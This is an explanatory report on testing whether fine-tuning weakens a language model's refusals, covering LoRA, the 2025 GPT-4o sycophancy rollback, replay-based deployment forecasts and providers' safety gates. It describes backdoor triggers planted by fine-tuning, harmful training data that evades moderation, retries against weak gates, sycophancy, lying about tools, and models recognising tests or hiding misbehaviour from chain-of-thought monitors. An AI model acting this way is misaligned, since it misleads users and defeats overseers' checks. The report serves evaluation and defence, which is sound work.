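# Testing whether a fine-tuning update will break a language model's safety alignment

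## What a weight update is and what a safety test must decide

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as answering a bank's customers or writing code in a house style. It costs much less than training a model from scratch, and companies do it routinely. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine every answer the model gives. The same numbers produce the model's refusals of harmful requests, so a developer who trains for one purpose can weaken those refusals without meaning to. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues argue in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that most well-intentioned developers probably do not know when this has happened. This is plausible because a model that has improved at its job looks like a success. Developers can test for the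 damage in several ways between training and release.

### How a model learns to refuse

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing. A model with only this training does not consistently refuse requests, so developers train it to do so afterwards. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human comparison with a model's own critiques against a written list of principles. Direct preference optimization trains on the pairs of answers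 without a separate scoring model.

The result is safety alignment, the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and to behave as the developer intends. It is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so later training can change it. It may also be shallow. Aliev and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal depended heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, which would explain why a small change can undo it. *DataShield* (2026) adds that models can still recognise harmful prompts after harmless fine-tuning but have become more compliant in general.

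### What fine-tuning does to a weight matrix

Most weights sit in large rectangular tables called weight matrices. In the notation of Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, a layer takes in a list of numbers h, its input activation, multiplies it by a matrix W and applies a simple function f, so that the output is y = f(Wh). Fine-tuning presents a prompt together with the wanted answer, measures how improbable the model finds that answer, and adjusts the weights to make it less so. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as the change Δθ to all the weights θ that minimises

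Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where sᵢ is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the wanted answer in training example i. The sum covers the training examples and nothing else. If some change makes those answers likelier and refusals rarer, no term in the formula counts against it.

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so ΔW has the same shape as W. A 4096 × 4096 matrix then has 16,777,216 trained numbers, and a large model has many such matrices.

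LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is a small rank that the developer picks. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until the first training step. Many implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor. LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers for each adapted matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 1/256 of what full fine-tuning would train. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

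The product BA is again a matrix of 16.8 million entries, but A reduces the layer's input to eight numbers, and B computes the whole change in output from those eight. A LoRA adapter is a small file containing only this change, and eight directions are few enough for a tester to examine. If the tester instead receives a fully fine-tuned model, or one whose maker has merged the adapter by storing W + BA as a single matrix, they have to subtract the old weights to find the change.

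Low rank does not guarantee a small effect on safety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) repaired damaged models with updates that were rank one in each modified matrix, raising the average safety score of eight models by about 8.5 points out of 100. The method adapts earlier research that used such edits to remove refusals.

### How the problem came to light

The result that started this line of research is from 2023 and concerns models that are now outdated. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 was the judge, the model that labels each answer, and scored answers from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rate is the share of prompts whose answer got a 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and cost less than 20 cents. For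 Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five training steps. Ordinary data also raised the rate, but by less. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model.

The effect persists in studies from 2025 and 2026, which repeat the experiment on newer models, mostly open-weight ones (models whose weights anyone can download) with one to eight billion weights. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B on ordinary tasks and measured harmful-response rates of 19% to 31% on the models they held out for evaluation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and saw its safety score, which comes from a separate scoring model, fall from about 5 to below 1. At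 first the weights moved quickly towards those of a copy trained on harmful data, while the score fell only from 5 to 4. Most of the drop in the score came later, when the weights were moving more slowly. A tester therefore cannot assume that safety declines in proportion to how far the weights move.

It is less settled how often training on harmless data does serious damage. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, trained three models on seven tasks at two learning rates (the size of each training step). Raising the rate tenfold increased the safety loss in all three models on most tasks. It also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes for the best task score may end up choosing the more damaging rate. The researchers present this as evidence against an earlier conclusion that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce harmful models by task training. They suggest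 that the earlier studies used low learning rates and models that were safer to begin with.

The results of Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, are milder. They kept the LoRA version with the best task accuracy, as a practitioner would, and put 1,840 harmful prompts to it. These are the percentages of answers that their judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labelled harmful:

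| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k (science questions) | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC (multiple choice) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Harm rose in 11 of the 16 cases, by less than three points in eight of them, and fell in the other five. The two largest rises are suspect. ARC teaches a model to reply with a single letter, and the researchers found that a Qwen3-4B model trained on it also answered harmful prompts with single letters. The judge had labelled many of these replies unsafe. The results also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

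Han and Takahashi tested fine-tuned models that other people had published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than that model, but one of the eight is the base model, which had no instruction training. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss. A model's stated purpose did not reliably predict its loss. A Llama variant whose makers had set out to remove its refusals lost 1.9 points, while a Qwen variant for writing code lost 13.5. Because the losses varied so much, knowing how a model was fine-tuned does not replace testing it.

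### The decision and its two errors

Typically, a developer has already tested and accepted one model, the incumbent, and must decide whether to release or block an updated version of it, the candidate. Before testing, the developer sets a margin, which is the largest increase in the harmful-response rate it will tolerate. The test must determine whether the candidate's rate exceeds the incumbent's by more than this margin.

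A safety test should compare an updated model with the incumbent rather than hold every model to the same pass mark, because models start from different places. On one set of harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured harmful-response rates of 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.5% for Mistral-7B before any fine-tuning. A pass mark of 20% would block an update that left the Mistral model's rate unchanged, but would allow one that doubled the Qwen model's rate.

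A safety test can make two kinds of error. If the incumbent's true rate is 5% and the margin is two points, releasing a candidate with a true rate of 9% is a false pass, and blocking one with a true rate of 6% is a false alarm. The tester has to estimate these rates from a judge's labels on a limited number of answers, and Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes in the set-up shift the scores. A false pass mostly harms the public. A false alarm takes up the developer's time and leads to retraining, and a team that gets many of them will start to discount the test. A stricter threshold reduces false passes but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires better measurement, through more prompts, a more reliable judge, or a closer look at the model.

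The harmful-response rate can also improve because a model refuses more requests, including harmless ones. One Qwen3-1.7B derivative in Han and Takahashi's sample scored 18.5 points better on safety than its parent but 29.7 points worse on answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Much of its apparent safety may be unwillingness to answer, and a gate based only on harmful prompts would pass it. Han and Takahashi also give the developer a third option, to patch the model and then release it. But their kind of patch is itself a weight update, so it creates a new candidate that needs its own test.

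### What the tester can see

The kind of test depends on what the tester can get hold of.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Put the same prompts to both models, have a judge label the answers, compare the rates |
| Weights | Compute ΔW and examine its size, rank and direction, without generating any answers |
| Internal activations | Run both models on the same prompts and compare the numbers inside them, for instance those that go with refusing |
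| Training data | Search for harmful examples, or estimate which examples would weaken refusals most, even before training |

Papers use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses grey-box access to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as some activations or token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, with no view of the internals. Stating exactly what a tester can access is safer than relying on these labels.

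According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only a model's outputs, while a company's own teams may have the weights and the training pipeline. Fine-tuning divides access differently. The customer of a hosted fine-tuning service knows the training data but can only query the finished model, because the provider keeps the weights. A firm that downloads a public fine-tune can inspect every weight and activation but often doesn't know what data the model was trained on.

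Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough to evaluate a minor update to an existing model. That may be true for dangerous capabilities, which they are writing about, but it is less convincing for refusals. In 2023, five training steps on ten examples, a minor update in terms of effort, were enough to make Llama-2 answer half of all harmful prompts.

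Each kind of access has its blind spots. Outputs are evidence about the prompts that someone thought to try. For the internals, Peng and colleagues split the change in a layer's output into two parts, approximately

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀),

where W₀ and h₀ are the original weights and input, f′ is the slope of f, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The term W₀Δh comes from a changed input and ΔW h₀ from changed weights. A layer that training never touched can therefore still produce a different output, because earlier layers now feed it different numbers. Conversely, activations that match on the tested prompts guarantee little about other prompts. Peng and colleagues conclude that a defence during training should restrain weights and activations together. For testing the point is weaker, since two models with identical weights throughout would also have identical activations on the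 same prompt, and a complete reading of ΔW leaves nothing out in principle. The difficulty is interpretation: nobody can look at 16.8 million numbers and read off what the model will now agree to do.

### Accidental and deliberate damage

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attacks that slip harmful examples into the training data from damage caused by careless selection of harmless data. The important difference for a tester is whether anyone has tried to hide the damage from the test.

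Accidental damage isn't deliberately hidden, so it tends to show on plain harmful prompts if the list is broad. Qi and colleagues found that harmless training consistently weakened safety more in some categories, including malware, fraud and political campaigning, than in others, so a list without those would understate the loss. Training on a narrow subject can also cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, known as emergent misalignment, which a list of harmful requests may miss entirely. A tester can narrow these gaps in coverage by asking more questions of more kinds.

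Adding more test prompts may not reveal deliberate damage. Qi and colleagues built a model that refused harmful requests nearly as reliably as the original on their benchmark, but complied with most of the same requests when the prompt contained a signal known only to the attacker. Testing it on ten thousand more ordinary prompts would have reduced the statistical error, but the model would still have wrongly passed. Screening the training data can also fail. In another experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples that no moderation tool flagged raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Qi and colleagues also warn that an attacker could search harmless datasets for the examples that most weaken refusals. The resulting training file would look just like one from a careless but honest customer.

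## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and tests on simulated user traffic

A well-funded developer that runs several kinds of test can still miss accidental damage from an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a habit that AI researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 29 April OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which describes the tests.

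### An update that passed its tests

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If that is right, testing each part of an update separately does not show that the combined update is safe.

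OpenAI then checked the combined model in four ways. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users but also included some high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Staff who knew the intended behaviour well talked to the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use.

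The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns and later said this was the wrong decision.

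OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and quotes the reply, in which ChatGPT supplied them.

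A test result covers only the behaviours that the test scores and the prompts that it samples. Running ten times as many mathematics questions or malicious requests would not have helped OpenAI detect flattery. The A/B test's failure is more instructive because that test did sample real use. However, its measures included thumbs ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

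Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates as well as large ones. The new evaluations cover the behaviour that OpenAI's release tests missed in this episode. Willingness to act on testers' unease probably matters more for catching problems that nobody has thought to test for, though it will presumably also bring more false alarms.

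### Replaying real conversations through the candidate

Another way to widen coverage is to take prompts from real users instead of writing them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe doing this at OpenAI. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the candidate model write the next answer. They left everything before the cut unchanged, including the earlier model's replies.

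A judge then labels the new answers. In the paper's notation, X is the candidate model, Y is the model that held the original conversations, and r_c(X → Y) is the share of X's answers in which the judge finds misbehaviour of category c. This share is used to forecast r_c(X), the rate of that misbehaviour once X is in real use. A separate automated audit searches the same answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the categories don't yet cover. After release, the developer runs the same judge on real traffic and compares the measured rate with the forecast.

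GPT-5 Thinking was the judge, using a written grading prompt for each of 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover misaligned conduct, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work the model has not done. No category covers general flattery. The closest ones cover encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs, so a repeat of the GPT-4o episode would be detected only if the audit found it or someone added flattery to the list.

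Replay is also limited in testing behaviour that develops over a conversation, because the candidate writes only one answer, after a history that a different model helped to produce, and the user never reacts to it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they tried several turns in preliminary experiments. This seems less settled for sycophancy, since OpenAI partly attributed its failure to not accounting for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

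### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4 the researchers preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they filed them publicly before seeing the outcomes:

- the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that each rate stays where it was for the previous model;
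- they are more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult conversations on which earlier models had misbehaved;
- no new type of misaligned behaviour occurs in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published results are based on the April forecasts.

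To score a forecast rate p against K cases in N real answers, they used the negative log-likelihood per answer,

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower the less surprising the real count is under the forecast. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
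| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The results do not support the first hypothesis. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours dominate that average, and the simulation's large gain on lying about tools roughly cancels its large loss on fabricated facts. Nine of the 20 rates also changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between the two models, and it is hard to forecast those more accurately than by assuming no change. The no-change assumption would still be useless as a release test, because it would pass every update.

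The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because, after seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The Challenging Prompts method was also weak because the researchers converted its scores into real-world rates by fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models.

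For a release decision, the direction of change may matter more than the exact rate. To predict the direction, the researchers compared the new model's simulated rate with its predecessor's. Across three releases, 13 disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so for seven. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero on the difficult prompts, so the method could not predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten, a much smaller gap.

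OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. But 12 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low, which is the kind of error that causes false passes. A developer relying on the forecasts would have expected harassment to fall when it rose. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast.

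Much of this error seems fixable. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real traffic, some rates still differed from the real ones, so the cause must lie in the simulated environment. They suspect that their software for generating answers differed from the live product's, and say they have since dealt with this. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what users ask. Rates also drifted from week to week while a single model was in service. In the median category, this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of the drift.

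### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester puts n prompts to a candidate and the judge finds no harmful answer. If the true harmful-response rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence the tester can rule out every p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the same arithmetic from the other side: with 100,000 samples, a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of producing at least one case.

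| Clean answers | Highest rate still compatible | Harmful answers per million such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 700,000 | 0.0004% | 4 |

Three hundred prompts is a respectable size for a hand-written safety test, but a model that passes all of them could still give a harmful answer to one prompt in every hundred. This bound, 3/n for n prompts, assumes that the judge detects every harmful answer. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also applies only to prompts like those tested, so a clean run on plain harmful requests sets no limit on the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests or to users in distress. If the incumbent already gives some harmful answers, the tester instead needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the candidate is worse by more than the allowed margin.

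Williams and colleagues needed a stricter test for their third hypothesis, because finding a new type of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new types. Divided equally among ten types, this allows each a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate that meets this condition is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, which would produce an average of 20 cases in the sample. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

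That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the audit notices everything it sees ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit, run retrospectively on simulated traffic, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was relatively common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would notice rarer behaviours. The 700,000 conversations were also real and collected after the release. The simulation before release drew on a sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, for which the same rule gives a threshold of one in 10,000.

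For behaviours already on the list, OpenAI puts the limit of measurement at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If a catastrophic failure happens only once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it, and the developer would need to simulate 30 million to raise that to 95%. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

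Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the imbalance. This would help the method catch rarer failures, but only if old conversations contain something that triggers them. A hidden trigger known only to an attacker, like the one Qi and colleagues built, would almost certainly be missing from users' past messages, no matter how many the developer replayed. To test for such triggers, a tester would need to use deliberately hostile prompts or inspect the model's weights and activations.

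### Privacy and who can run the test

The prompts in a deployment simulation come from people's real conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and it automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before the analysis. It published only aggregate rates. It excluded Temporary Chats, enterprise customers and traffic from the API (which other companies' software uses to access the model), as well as conversations with attached files, which it had to drop for technical reasons. These exclusions help protect people, but they also narrow the forecast, so a business that uses the model through the API learns little from the study about its own users.

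A company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers may be better placed, because logs from the model it already deploys record exactly the use it cares about, and it can use them if its customers have agreed. Outside auditors and companies launching their first assistant have no such logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors consented to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. The method still picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

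This is useful for ordinary chat but much less useful for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to agents' work. About two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

### Whether a model can tell replay from real use

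A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than written evaluations are, and Williams and colleagues found this to be true for GPT-5.2. They gave full transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to label each one as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI's summary, 5.1% of simulated ones. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for remarks about being under evaluation for alignment. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was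 within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because their work depends on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' replies. When the second model had no extra information, a judging model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one in only 11.6% of side-by-side comparisons. The figure rose to 49.5% when the second model also had the original transcript, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The figure would be 50% if the judging model could not tell the transcripts apart.

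The evidence from a newer model is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff, both starting from the same point in each task. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra's simulated transcripts passed for real ones 42.6% of the time.

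OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had expressed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This would not exclude tasks in which a model was aware but did not say so. OpenAI's other tests found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and the flags in the simulation depended on reading the chain of thought. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

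## Pass marks for customers' fine-tuned models, and how repeatable the scores are

Simulating a deployment takes a lot of data and work for a single release. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has to decide whether to release a model every time a customer's training job finishes, so it automates the test and sets a pass mark. OpenAI and Microsoft both do this, but neither describes its check in enough detail for an outsider to work out how often it is wrong.

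### The checks at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI tests a finished fine-tune before the customer can use it. Its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists 13 categories of harm, including hate, threats, illicit advice, propaganda, violence, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in 2025 and published the log of one job, in which the safety evaluation took about 13 minutes.

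Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, runs safety checks before and after fine-tuning, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. It first screens the training data and fails the job before training starts if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the new model and scores the answers for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Customers cannot change the thresholds. A customer whose model fails learns which categories caused the failure, but the service stores only whether the model is deployable. For its general safety evaluations of customers' applications, Microsoft uses one GPT-4o model to write attacks and another to label the answers on a four-step scale from very low to high risk. The fine-tuning check probably works in a similar way, because it uses Azure's built-in safety metrics.

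Neither company's description gives the test prompts, the number of prompts or the thresholds. The companies have a good reason to keep the prompts secret, since a customer could otherwise train a model to refuse exactly those. They have less reason to withhold the number of prompts, because knowing the number would help a cheat very little, and nobody can calculate the check's error rates without it.

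A customer reports in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's safety check although an earlier one, trained with the same data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), had passed. The data paired questions about data analysis with the steps for answering them. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. This sounds like a false alarm caused by a change in the check, but it is one customer's account and the reply does not explain the cause.

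A pass does not guarantee that a fine-tuned model still behaves like the original. Fraser and colleagues found that their GPT-4o-mini fine-tunes fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original model. They saw the opposite in open-weight models, and took the difference as a sign that OpenAI had built extra protection into its service. Yet one fine-tune that had passed OpenAI's check wrote a threat to kill someone for voting, and the researchers saw nothing like that from the original model. Partway through the tests, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test prompts asked for it, and they had to finish without those prompts.

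### Where the services stand at the end of 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will happen on 14 January. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both, but a customer who switches to a different model has to test for safety from the beginning. The fine-tuning guide also advises customers to run their own evaluations, but OpenAI's hosted tool for this was due to shut down on 30 November 2026.

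Azure's service will last somewhat longer. In May 2026 Microsoft said that existing customers could train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models until at least April 2027, and keep their fine-tuned versions deployed until October 2027. In its description of the safety check, Microsoft still calls GPT-4o and GPT-4 its most advanced models for fine-tuning, so the check may have changed since that description was written.

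Other providers rely more on the customer or on monitoring after release. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers customers' own versions of Nova models, which they build through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It describes classifiers that can scan the inputs and outputs of deployed models, and AWS may suspend a customer who breaks its rules. The document mentions no pass mark before release, and AWS lets customers adjust their models' safety and content moderation settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after the tuning job, which is still in preview. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, sets conditions for using the company's models and any modified versions, including through its fine-tuning platform, Tinker. These companies may run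 checks that they do not describe, but customers cannot count on that. Developers who fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machines have no provider to run a check.

### What a fixed pass mark lets through

Since the real thresholds are secret, an invented rule has to serve as the example. Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful prompts to a model, one answer each, and passes it if at most 5 answers are harmful. If the model's true harmful-response rate is p, the chance of passing is the binomial sum

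P(pass) = Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are harmful. The table compares this rule with one that allows 50 harmful answers in 1,000.

| True harmful-response rate | Passes with at most 5 of 100 | Passes with at most 50 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 62% | 54% |
| 8% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 12% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

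With 100 prompts, nearly one in five models with a true rate of 8% pass, and 8% of models with a true rate of only 3% fail. Using 1,000 prompts nearly eliminates both errors, but a model whose true rate is exactly 5% passes about half the time however many prompts are used. A developer who wants such models to pass reliably has to set the pass mark somewhat above 5%.

Retries make a weak check easier to pass. When a model fails, Azure invites the customer to review the training data and resubmit, and Microsoft does not charge for a training run that ends in a failed model check. Under the invented rule, a customer whose models all have a true rate of 8% has a 63% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A provider could reduce that chance by testing with more prompts after each failure, or by counting earlier failures against later attempts.

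Having many categories, however, makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a provider applied the invented rule separately to 13 categories, and a model had a true rate of 3% in each. Its chance of passing any one category would be 0.92, so its chance of passing all 13 would be 0.92¹³, or about one in three, if the results in different categories are independent. A gate with more categories therefore needs either more lenient thresholds or more prompts to keep the false alarm rate the same.

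A fixed mark also doesn't account for how safe the incumbent was. An update that raised the harmful-response rate sixfold, from 0.5% to 3%, would still pass the invented rule 92% of the time. This matters less to a provider with only a few base models, because it can choose a suitable mark for each. A developer updating a single model can avoid the problem with a paired comparison, which runs the same prompts on the incumbent and the candidate.

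### Repeating the test and repeating the training

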